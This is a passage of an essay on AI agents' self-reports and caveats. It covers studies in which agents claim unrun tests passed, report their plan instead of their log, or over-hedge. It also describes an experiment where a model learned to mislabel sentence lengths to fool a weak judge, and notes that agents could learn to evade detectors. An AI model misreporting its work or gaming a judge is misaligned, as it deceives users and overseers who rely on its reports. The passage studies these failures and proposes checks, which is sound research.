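*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) comes closer to measuring what agents leave out of their reports. The study compared agents' final messages in SWE-chat with logs of everything the agents had done. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Leaving actions out isn't necessarily a fault, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

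Only about 5% of the claims in these reports concerned something the agent had *not* done. That includes statements such as "I did not modify the config", so statements about missing checks must be rarer still. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not count the checks that agents had skipped, so their results don't show what share of missing checks agents disclose. That share largely determines whether flagging only some missing checks is worse than a blanket disclaimer in the footer.

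### Why agents overstate their work

One proposed cause is training that rewards the appearance of completion. Tang and colleagues suggest that AI developers can easily reward code that passes tests, but find honest reporting harder to measure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which rewards taught a model to make false claims. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged the result. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its scores from the weak judge rose while its true accuracy fell.

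OpenAI deliberately chose a weak judge, so the experiment shows that rewards can produce false claims but not how often they do so in commercial training. Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026, even as objections overall became less frequent, which would fit their explanation. But the growth was not significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions. Command-line sessions had a higher share of such reports and became more common, which could explain part of the rise.

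Agents may also lose track of what they did during a long task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the agent's stated plan and its log. When an agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent had strayed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). So an agent that planned to rehearse a migration but skipped the rehearsal might still report having done it.

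The evidence for lost context is still indirect. The comparison is coarse because most reports made few claims. A report that resembles the plan may also be accurate about the outcome. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4% of all episodes to lost context, although they could not determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate self-reports.

The best-documented cause is inferring a broad result from a narrow check. The 56 claims that treated an intermediate step as proof of a working feature are examples. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents relied on their own tests when submitting work, even though those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and then the tests will pass. Neither better memory nor a sincere effort to report what it ran would prevent this.

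### Training models to admit failures

OpenAI's word-count experiment was part of a test of *confessions*. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, it writes a second message that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. During training, a judge rewards this message only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the original answer. In the letter example, the model wrote in its confession that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

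*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might learn to be honest in its confession even if it can fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes 10% of the time and cheating passes 50% of the time, so training favours cheating. Denying the cheating in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can easily point out how it did so, and the judge can easily confirm it. If this succeeds more than half of the time, admitting the cheating earns the higher reward. In the word-count experiment, the same weak judge scored both messages, and the confessions became more accurate as the letters got worse.

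Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

Most of the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. The method should therefore work better for a test the agent knows it skipped than for output it misread, as with "All clean". Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly and still not raise problems that nobody thought to ask about. The rehearsal on real data would appear in a confession only if the model recognised that the task required it.

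The model writes a confession as a separate message when the system requests one, so a developer benefits only if the product shows her the confession or turns it into a notice. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Checking claims automatically

Before the developer sees an agent's report, another program can compare it with the agent's records. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in a report, compares them with the preceding records, and looks for the kinds of error in the researchers' classification. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

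FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector caught about 420 of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims, and the baseline caught about 290. FaithDetector raised about 40 false alarms, and the baseline raised about 80. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector detected that the list had a "Load more" button instead, and the baseline missed it.

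The score measures agreement with human reviewers, who read the same records and had to decide what counts as support. One agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file. The file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded, so the reviewers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The researchers left out claims they couldn't judge from the records, and warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

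FaithDetector's alarms would become less reliable if agents made fewer unfaithful claims. In this sample, about one claim in five was unfaithful, and 91% of the alarms were correct. If only 20 claims in 1,000 were unfaithful, the detector would catch about 17 of them and raise about 22 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

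Other attempts at automatic checking did much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, it classified 67% as supported by the log, while a human reader accepted only 36%. Advani tested whether five language models could tell if customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, apparently because of confident closing messages. A much simpler program, trained to detect words and phrases that accompany false success, scored about 0.83. When each method flagged a tenth of the conversations, the simple program found 72% of the false successes and the best language model found 13%.

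FaithDetector used a newer model, but it also had an easier job. It compared particular claims with particular records, while Advani's models had to judge whether a whole task had succeeded. Judging finished code directly is harder still. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether implementations were correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A second assistant's opinion that the migration script looks fine is therefore much less useful to the developer than confirmation that the rehearsal appears in the log.

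An outside check of the work itself can help even when it gives the agent very little information. In the same study, a single message that verification had failed, followed by one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing tests helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The repairs sometimes broke working code. Outside checks may also have helped in Advani's study. False success made up only 3% of failures in telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result, but nearly half in airline and retail conversations, where only the agent could act on the system. However, the study had only one telecom setting, which may have differed in other ways.

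### Notes generated from the log

Checking some claims requires no judgment. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent reported "All tests pass," but its log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. An ordinary program could catch this by looking for a test command in the log. The researchers suggest that an interface mark any claim about an outcome when the log contains no action that could have verified it.

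The software could write the status note itself, so that the note wouldn't depend on the model to recall and report its work accurately. It could list the commands that ran, their results and whether the agent edited the code afterwards. For an assistant that searches the web, the software could list which cited pages the assistant opened, but it couldn't show whether the assistant interpreted them correctly.

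Such a note would be accurate but not always sufficient. For the misdirected pull request, it would correctly state that 225 tests had passed and name the branch that received the changes, but the developer would still have to notice that the branch was wrong. In the Biome case, the log contained only the filtered output, so the note could report that the tool had run but not that the code was free of errors.

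A log also contains no entry for a check that nobody attempted. To report that the migration script had not run on real data, the software would need a list of expected checks. The company could write one for each kind of work. The list for a migration could include unit tests, a rehearsal on copied data and a trial of undoing the migration, and the software could mark which of these appeared in the log. That would catch the missing rehearsal every time, but it would miss any check the company had not thought to list.

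## The complaint that constant caveats are paternalistic

Suppose the company writes that list of expected checks, and its software correctly notes under every script which ones are missing. A developer might still wish the notes would go away. People who object to caveats may have any of three complaints in mind:

- Caveats waste the reader's time.
- Caveats treat a competent adult as though she couldn't judge for herself.
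- Caveats protect the company more than the user.

A caveat can be open to one of these complaints and not the others, though the complaints are easy to confuse. A line buried in a company's terms of use wastes almost nobody's time, but it may exist only to protect the company. A two-word reminder can be insulting even if it takes no time to read.

### Wasted time

A footer takes much longer to follow than to read. If the developer spends two seconds reading "AI can make mistakes, please check" on each of the 100 scripts, she spends less than four minutes in total. In the earlier example, checking every script would have taken her 1,000 minutes and saved her 740.

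Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues warn in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) that cautious medical advice from AI models could add to the overuse of health care. They collected 908 answers from four models to 227 questions that patients had posted online. A doctor and a psychologist judged that online advice was enough, at least at first, for 77 of the questions. Only 30 of the 908 answers did not recommend a medical professional, so at least 278 of the 308 answers to those 77 questions (90%) recommended one, if only in case the symptoms persisted.

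However, the correlation between an answer's length and how strongly it recommended seeing a doctor was almost zero (about −0.04), so the recommendations weren't what made the answers long.

### Liability as a motive

In spring 2026, users noticed that Microsoft's terms of use described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told them not to rely on it for important advice. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) contrasts this with how Microsoft promotes Copilot to businesses, and suggests that a lawyer may have gone too far in protecting the company from liability.

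According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, a Microsoft spokesperson called the line "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, and similar wording had been in the terms since 2023. The company promised to change it. If that explanation is right, the line stayed in place after the product had changed, which can easily happen when a caveat doesn't depend on what the product does. xAI and OpenAI use plainer wording in their terms, asking users not to treat output as their only source of facts or as professional advice.

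A warning that a company writes for its own protection can still be good advice. The motive matters mainly because it affects the wording. A company worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer a caveat that covers every possible fault, whereas the developer needs one that covers the particular fault she might be facing. A specific statement such as "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" could even help somebody who sued, because it records in writing that a particular check was missing. This account of how companies think is a guess, and courts have given vague warnings less weight than a cautious lawyer might hope.

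### Whether a disclaimer restricts anyone

Gerald Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because she believes it will be good for them. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is a typical example.

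A disclaimer doesn't meet the condition about liberty, because the developer can run the script whatever the footer says. Dworkin makes the same point about warning labels on cigarette packets. The disclaimer may not meet the condition about motive either. If the company added it to avoid lawsuits, it wasn't acting only for the user's good. So a critic who thinks that a footer is nothing but legal cover can't also call it paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. (A company may have both motives, and Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strict.)

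Leaving out a caveat can come closer to paternalism than including it. Dworkin counts withholding information a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and one of his examples is a doctor who doesn't tell patients the truth about their condition. A company that hid the missing rehearsal from the developer to avoid worrying her would be treating her in much the same way.

Even people who oppose most paternalism accept interventions much stronger than a warning. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can explain the danger to him because he speaks another language, a *soft paternalist* would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about it. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him. Telling the developer that nobody has rehearsed the migration warns her of a specific risk without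 holding her back. A blanket disclaimer is more like a sign on every bridge saying that bridges can be unsafe, which wouldn't tell the man that this one is damaged.

In a looser sense of the word, a footer meant to help users would be paternalistic. Cass Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as *nudges*, which he and Richard Thaler regard as paternalistic because they aim to make people better off, even though they leave every choice open. But Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would do just as well as "paternalism" here, and few people would object to a footer for being benevolent.

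### Advice as an insult

The charge of paternalism is harder to dismiss if it doesn't depend on liberty. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), Cornell argues that paternalism is objectionable for the same reason that an insult is. He considers an act paternalistic if it offers someone a benefit and implies that the actor knows better than that person what is good for them.

Information alone can carry that implication. Cornell suggests that anyone who doubts this should go to the nearest McDonald's and politely tell everybody in the queue the nutritional content of what they eat. The customers could still order whatever they liked, but they would have good reason to be annoyed, even though the information was accurate. Similarly, a stranger who tells a man that he dresses badly has insulted him even if it is true.

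Repeating a caveat makes it more paternalistic. Cornell thinks that an occasional intervention is compatible with respect, but that someone who is persistently nagged about all sorts of things has every right to object, because the nagging implies that the nagger generally has better judgment. If a developer has been moving databases for twenty years and an AI adds "please check" to each of the 100 scripts it writes for her in a month, she is reminded 100 times of something she teaches trainees in their first week.

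George Tsai similarly argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it stems from distrust of their ability to weigh those reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. Philosophers usually regard giving reasons as the respectful way to influence people.

Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, objects that the insult theory makes secret paternalism impossible, because a policy can't express an insult if nobody knows its motive. The theory would also let a government escape the charge of paternalism through good public relations. By the same reasoning, a company could stop its footer from being paternalistic by convincing users that the lawyers had insisted on it, which seems too easy. Turner prefers to explain what is wrong with paternalism in terms of autonomy, and on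 that view the footer is again hard to fault.

### Replies to the charge

Even if Cornell is right, the developer's complaint applies to only part of the footer. Any insult is in "please check", because "AI can make mistakes" is an admission about the assistant and hardly implies that the assistant knows better than she does. Cornell himself notes that intervening in a friend's smoking is less objectionable when a fellow smoker does it.

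The footer also isn't written for her in particular. A shop owner who has never heard of a rehearsal may see the same words and learn something from them. Showing the caveat only to people who seem inexperienced would be a compromise, but on Cornell's theory it could be more insulting. In his example from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Edward Casaubon leaves his wife his estate on condition that she doesn't marry one particular man, Will Ladislaw. Cornell thinks the singling out is what hurts. A user who discovered that the assistant had classed him as a beginner might likewise mind that more than a notice shown to everyone.

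A mistake may also harm other people. If the migration fails, customers' parcels go to the wrong addresses, and a caveat added for the customers' sake isn't paternalistic towards the developer. The harm to customers can also change what she ought to do. In the earlier example, a check took 10 minutes and a missed fault wasted 100 minutes of her time, so she had no reason to check scripts with a 7.4% chance of a fault. If each fault also wasted 100 minutes of her customers' time, a check would be worthwhile, counting everyone's time, when the chance of a fault was above 10/200, or 5%, and she should check all of those scripts.

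Cornell describes objecting to every instance of paternalism as a bit arrogant, since everyone misjudges things. People misjudge AI advice too, as the experiment with law-school questions showed.

The last reply is that an expert can skip the caveat. This takes her only a second or two, but she may get into the habit of skipping whatever appears there, including a notice she needs. A setting that turned the reminders off would be better for her. It would also meet the objection in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, that unwanted persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. An assistant that kept adding "please check" after she had asked it to stop would be hard to defend on any of these theories.

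### Whether a targeted statement can patronise

"I have not run this migration on a copy of the real data" is much less open to the charge of paternalism. It gives the engineer a fact about the work that even the most experienced engineer couldn't know without being told or checking the log. Telling her implies nothing about her judgment, and she can decide what to do about it. "You should always rehearse a migration before running it" is more open to the charge because it advises her on a job she already knows.

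According to Cornell, what an act expresses depends partly on the justifications available for it, and an act is more likely to be insulting if every available justification is insulting. The assistant had a respectful reason to mention the missing run, since the developer had no other easy way of knowing about it. But the only justification for telling her to rehearse migrations in general would be that she might not know to do so or might forget.

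By that test, a targeted statement can still patronise. If the assistant corrects the spelling of a comment and adds that it has not rerun the unit tests, there is little reason to say so except that she might not see that the change is harmless. The same goes for telling her what she already knows. If she has just told the assistant that it can't access the real data, she doesn't need to hear that it didn't use them.

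Explanations are harder to get right, because the same words can help one reader and irritate another. The shop owner may need the clause "so addresses without a postcode may be lost", but the engineer might feel she was having her own work explained to her. Still, reading a few unnecessary words is a smaller problem for her than losing an address table would be for him.

### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

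In medicine, one familiar caveat has become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They also tested models that can read images on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They submitted each question or image three times per model, running even the older models in early 2025.

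The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer made explicit that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to consult a doctor did not count. In the 2022 model, 26.3% of answers to the health questions had a disclaimer. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The trend is based on only four yearly averages, and the 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the rate also fell within companies, so a changing mix of companies can't fully explain the decline. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

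The result for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the rates for all four 2025 models gives about 10%.

"I am not a doctor" describes a model's qualifications, so the decline in its use doesn't directly show whether models disclose unchecked work. The statement is true whether the model looked up a drug interaction in a reliable database or answered from memory. The researchers didn't count targeted statements such as "I have not checked this against your other prescriptions." They also didn't count the footers that companies display in their own apps, because they accessed the models through APIs.

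Reis and colleagues provide a partial follow-up. They tested four models in July 2025 and graded each answer on a five-point scale, from no caveat, through a general disclaimer, to urgent advice to see a doctor. About 97% of answers recommended a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a recommendation nor a disclaimer. Three of the models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3) were in both studies. Grok 3 never included a disclaimer in the first study, but 89% of its answers in the second advised the patient outright to see a doctor.

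The advice also varied with the urgency of the question. By Reis and colleagues' counts, only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions did not explicitly advise seeing a doctor, and only 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions recommended urgent care. However, they recorded only the strongest caveat in each answer, so we can't tell from their results how often "I am not a doctor" appeared beside a referral. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, also did most of the grading, though its grades agreed moderately well with those of two doctors.

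The decline in disclaimers can be read as models dropping clutter, since they stopped repeating a fact that most users know and kept the advice on what to do. It can also be read as a loss of protection for patients. Sharma and colleagues take this second view and want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suspects that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust. He argues that a company which leaves users to judge the answers frees itself of the obligation to give correct advice. The complaint about Copilot's terms was nearly the reverse, that the disclaimer itself freed the company of responsibility.

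For patients who describe new symptoms, the first reading is more plausible. General disclaimers have had weak and mixed effects in experiments, and models from mid-2025, at least, still seem to make referrals. The evidence about medicines is less reassuring. Reis and colleagues excluded patients already under treatment for their complaint, so their study provides little evidence on whether referrals have replaced disclaimers when people ask about drugs they take. There may have been few disclaimers to replace, since even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, did so in only 0.3% of its answers about the safety of medicines.

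## When and how to say that a check was not made

Some companies are deliberately removing caveats. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. An assistant can meet both aims if it can tell necessary caveats from unnecessary ones.

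### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Users can't override the highest levels, and they can override *user-level* defaults only by asking explicitly. They can override *guidelines* even by implication, so someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has also allowed it to swear. OpenAI prefers to classify instructions as guidelines wherever possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

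OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level defaults, which shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Different caveats plausibly belong in different categories. "AI can make mistakes, please check" is close to a matter of style, so a user's brisk manner might be reason enough to drop it. Saying that a migration script was not run on real data is a matter of truthfulness, at least where silence would mislead the developer, so her brisk manner wouldn't be a reason to leave it out.

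OpenAI's example of an unwanted addition involves a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A model breaks OpenAI's rules if it opens with ethical questions for the user to answer, and the user learns nothing about the plan from them.

Two of OpenAI's rules come closer to covering missing checks. Under the first, a model that can't carry out an instruction should normally say so and then follow the remaining instructions. Under the second, in place since September 2025, agents should disclose irreversible actions. So an assistant should tell the developer if it couldn't do a rehearsal she had asked for, or if it permanently deleted the old address column. Neither rule covers a missing rehearsal that she merely assumed would happen. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so the rules aren't evidence of how the models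 behave.

Guidance for coding agents is more specific. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's prompting documentation as an example, which asks agents to report the commands they ran and the results. But they think the main gap is between what an agent actually did and the broader outcome it claims to have achieved.

### Three conditions

An assistant should consider making a check before disclosing that it skipped it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default did not apply. The agent could have honestly said "I have not tried a search", but reading the code that ran the search would have exposed the fault.

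Some checks take too long, are too risky or need access that the assistant doesn't have. For these, there are three plausible conditions for making a targeted statement:

1. The reader would probably expect the check.
2. An error that the check could catch would matter.
3. Knowing that the check is missing would change what the reader does.

The first condition comes from the argument about implicature. If nobody expects a check, not mentioning that it was skipped creates no false belief. Taken literally, though, the condition excludes some of the people who most need the statement, such as a shop owner who has never heard of rehearsing a migration and so doesn't expect it. It would also reward neglect, because if assistants seldom rehearsed migrations, users would stop expecting them to, and the assistants would no longer have to say that they hadn't. And an assistant may not know who its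 reader is. OpenAI points out that when a business builds an application on its model, the model cannot tell whether there is a separate end user.

A better test would be what a competent person doing the same job would normally check. An engineer would rehearse the migration whether or not the customer knew what a rehearsal was. This test is less useful for new kinds of work, where nobody has settled what the normal checks are.

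The second condition excludes statements about things that hardly matter. Yang and colleagues likewise advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. In one report they examined, a comparison of directories was still usable despite a wrong count. In another, a developer who believed a fix was already in a pull request could have relied on software that didn't contain it.

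However, an assistant often can't judge the stakes. OpenAI acknowledges that its model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The same migration script could be for a student's practice database or for the only copy of a company's addresses. When the assistant can't tell, it could go by how hard an error would be to undo, which is also a reason to disclose irreversible actions. This is only a rough guide, since a wrong sales figure is easy to correct but may cause harm before anyone notices it.

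The third condition seems too strict if the only drawback of a statement is the time it takes to read. In the earlier example, checking an untested script took the developer 10 minutes and saved her 20 on average, since 20% of those scripts had a fault that would waste 100 minutes. Each statement she acts on saves her an average of 10 minutes overall. If she needs five seconds to read one, the statements are worth reading as long as she acts on at least one in 120.

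The larger cost is to her attention. Suppose each pointless statement lowers by half a percentage point the chance that she acts on each of the next 30 useful ones. It then loses her

30 × 0.005 × 10 = 1.5 minutes,

which is 18 times as long as it took to read. Nobody has measured this effect for AI statements, and the half point is invented, but any effect of that size would make a strict condition sensible.

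The third condition would also give the assistant no reason to make such statements to a user who ignores them, so it would tell the most careless users the least. She may also need the information later. If parcels start going to the wrong addresses, a developer who knows that nobody rehearsed the migration can guess where to look. The condition should therefore be that the information *could reasonably* change what she does, now or later.

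With these changes, the second and third conditions are enough to decide whether a statement belongs in the message. The first affects how bad it would be to leave the statement out. The developer would be misled if she expects a rehearsal. The shop owner wouldn't be misled if he doesn't expect one, but he would still need the statement. Missing checks that don't meet those conditions can go in a log for anyone who wants them.

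Applying the conditions takes judgment, so they are closer to what OpenAI calls a decision rubric (a list of considerations for gray areas) than to a mechanical rule. No experiment has compared a model that follows them with one that discloses every missing check.

### Wording the statement

The wording that Yang and colleagues propose for a claim of success names the *artifact* or version, the *conditions* of the check, the supporting *record* and what *remains unverified*. In their OpenCode plugin case, the agent could have reported its 19-millisecond test, which used a mock client instead of the real service, in any of these ways:

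- **Overstated:** "The rebuilt plugin initialises in 19 ms, so it should start normally without hanging."
- **Accurate:** "The rebuilt plugin initialised in 19 ms in a standalone test with a mock client. I have not started it in OpenCode."
- **Over-hedged:** "I rebuilt the plugin and ran a test, but I can't be sure that any of it works. Please test everything yourself."

The overstated version is close to what the agent wrote. Yang and colleagues accept that "should" and the agent's request that the user try again both left some room for doubt. But the user couldn't learn from "should" that the test had left out the part most likely to cause trouble.

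The user would lose a useful result with the over-hedged version, although it contains no false statement and a cautious company might even prefer it. When the plugin hung on the next attempt, a user with the accurate version could have started with whatever the mock client had replaced. The advice to "test everything" would not have helped the user choose where to begin.

An agent can also over-hedge when it corrects itself. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places on a website, but it had missed one of them, a button on a chart. In a good correction, the agent would say that it missed the button and that the other six tooltips were added. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the false statement, but the user would have to recheck work that was already done.

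A model rewarded in training only for avoiding false claims could learn to claim very little. Yang and colleagues suggest a test in which evaluators compare an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report based on the same record of work. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting.

Looking for a supporting record might also lead an agent to notice that it doesn't have one. In the case that opens Yang and colleagues' paper, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code and said, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that split the table-creating instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, as all of them did. If the agent had needed to cite a record for "ensures",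 it would have found only its own edit. It could then have checked whether the tables existed, or written, "I have added calls that should create the tables, but I have not restarted the server."

Four elements are a lot for a short message, so an assistant can leave out any that are obvious. If there is only one version of the script, the assistant needn't give a version number. A less experienced reader may also need to know what could go wrong or how to make the missing check. Nobody has tested the proposed wording or compared it with a shorter form.

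### Hard cases

If an assistant can't run code or open web pages, "I have not run this" is true of all the code it writes, so the statement can only be a blanket disclaimer. The company should disclose the limit once, where new users will see it, and update the notice if it adds those abilities. The assistant should still mention the limit when it matters to a particular request. If a user asks it to test a script, it has to say that it can't, and if a user writes "now that you've tested it", it should correct the mistake.

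Suppose an assistant writes a review with 60 citations and opens 55 of the sources. It should mark the other five where the review cites them and give the total once at the top. If the main conclusion depends on one of the five, it should say that at the top too. "Some citations may not have been verified" and "I opened 55 of the 60 sources" are both true, and the second is more precise, but neither identifies the five. A reader who wanted to check them would have to open all 60, which at four minutes each would take 240 minutes instead of 20.

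The assistant also has to say whether it only opened the 55 sources or compared them with the sentences that cite them. The reason for leaving out the other five matters too. A source behind a paywall is unchecked. But if the assistant searched for a source and couldn't find it, it did make a check, and the result was bad. Calling that source "not opened" would understate the problem.

A user's request for no caveats is an explicit instruction, so under OpenAI's scheme it could override even a user-level default. But most people who write "no caveats" are probably tired of "consult a professional" and "AI can make mistakes". They are less likely to want the assistant to hide which tests it ran. A sensible assistant would drop the general warnings and keep "Unit tests pass; not run on real data" as part of its account of the work.

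She might mean that as well, and if she says so, the assistant can leave it out. It should then avoid wording that implies the check was made, for example by writing "here is the script" instead of "the migration is ready". Silence is harder to justify when the instruction comes from a business that has built a product on the model. OpenAI gives such a business's instructions more authority than the user's, but the omission would mislead the user, who never agreed to it.

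The length of a script is a poor guide to whether a missing check matters. If a one-line script counts the lines in a file, a statement that nobody tested it would fail the second condition. But if it deletes every log file older than 30 days, a misplaced character could make it delete the wrong folder. The assistant should normally test a one-line script anyway, since doing so is usually quick. For the deletion, it could first run a version that only lists the files the script would remove.

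When the assistant could not make a check, it should say so and explain why. If it writes only "I have not run it on the real data", the developer may reply "then run it". If it writes "I could not run it on the real data because I have no access to the database", she knows that she has to run it herself or provide access. "Could not" can also become an excuse, so the assistant should mention what it tried. "The database refused the connection" is more useful than "testing was not possible", and she can look for the refusal in the log.

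Some checks are impossible to make in advance. For example, nobody can see how the new tables perform in the Christmas rush before it starts. In that case, the assistant should say what to watch for, such as failed deliveries on the first busy day.

The assistant may also not know whether it made a check. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT conversations can grow too long for the model to process, and that the system then drops part of the history, possibly without the user knowing. If the missing part might contain the record of a test, the accurate statement is "I can no longer see whether I ran this," rather than "tested" or "not tested."

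In systems with several agents, subordinate agents often send condensed summaries to a coordinating agent, and a person may see only the final report. Caveats can be lost along the way. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that named one audio function as the definite cause of a silence, although a delegated assessment had suggested only that the function's output *might* not be receiving audio.

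If each handover has an 80% chance of preserving a caveat, the chance that it survives three is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that progress records keep established results and their evidence separate from a list of pending checks. Software could copy that list unchanged from one agent to the next, removing an item only when the log shows that the check took place. The list can be longer than a person would tolerate because software can filter it before anyone reads it. The three conditions then apply to the person at the end of the chain.

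A correction also has to appear everywhere a reader might find the error. The agent that miscounted a project's pending tasks had to correct a status file as well as its message, because another agent resuming the work might have read only the file.

The receiving agent may also treat a fact differently from an instruction. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in tool output, although its models may sometimes treat relevant output as having some authority when this fits what the user wants. A subordinate agent's summary could reach the coordinator as tool output. The coordinator might then ignore "Please rehearse this migration", but it can still use the information in "rehearsal: not run" to carry out the user's request.

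### Combining a standing notice with targeted statements

A standing notice suits facts that hold for all of an assistant's work. These include the tools it lacks, its approximate error rate, and how to interpret a message that doesn't mention a check. A company could show the following when somebody first uses its coding assistant:

"This assistant can run your project's tests, but it can rehearse a migration only if you give it a copy of the data. Each message lists the checks the assistant made, and you can assume that it made no others."

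The message about the migration could then be short: "The migration script is written and all unit tests pass. I have not run it on a copy of the real data." It covers only this script because the notice already describes the assistant and how to read its messages. To keep the two separate, a company could tell the model to leave out any caveat that would be equally true of every message it writes.

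There should be an exception when a general limit matters unusually much to the task. A developer who read six months ago that the assistant can't see her live database may have forgotten this when she asks why the database is slow. The assistant can reasonably remind her once, in an answer that depends on that limit.

Someone also has to plan the notice and the model's messages together. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes only the model, while users interact with a product that has other parts. If one team writes the notice and another trains the model, users could easily get the same warning twice or not at all.

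Showing the notice only at first use would reduce repetition and perhaps habituation, but people might forget it. A company could show it again when a user returns after a long absence or when the assistant's abilities change, and keep it in the help menu in between. No published experiment has tested this combination, alone or against a permanent footer.

### Where to put the statement

A targeted statement should normally appear next to the claim it limits. If "all unit tests pass" is in the first line and "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" comes four paragraphs later, a developer who reads only the first line will miss the limit. OpenAI's release notes suggest that its models have been changing in ways that help. An update in February 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first, and one in March 2026 made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer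 phrases such as "If you want…", which users may have learned to skip.

The statement should also look different from routine notices, and readers shouldn't have to open a menu to see it. The research on browser warnings gives both recommendations some indirect support, since people were more likely to click through warnings that resembled routine messages and rarely opened extra detail. No experiment has compared putting a statement about a missing check at the beginning of a message with putting it at the end.

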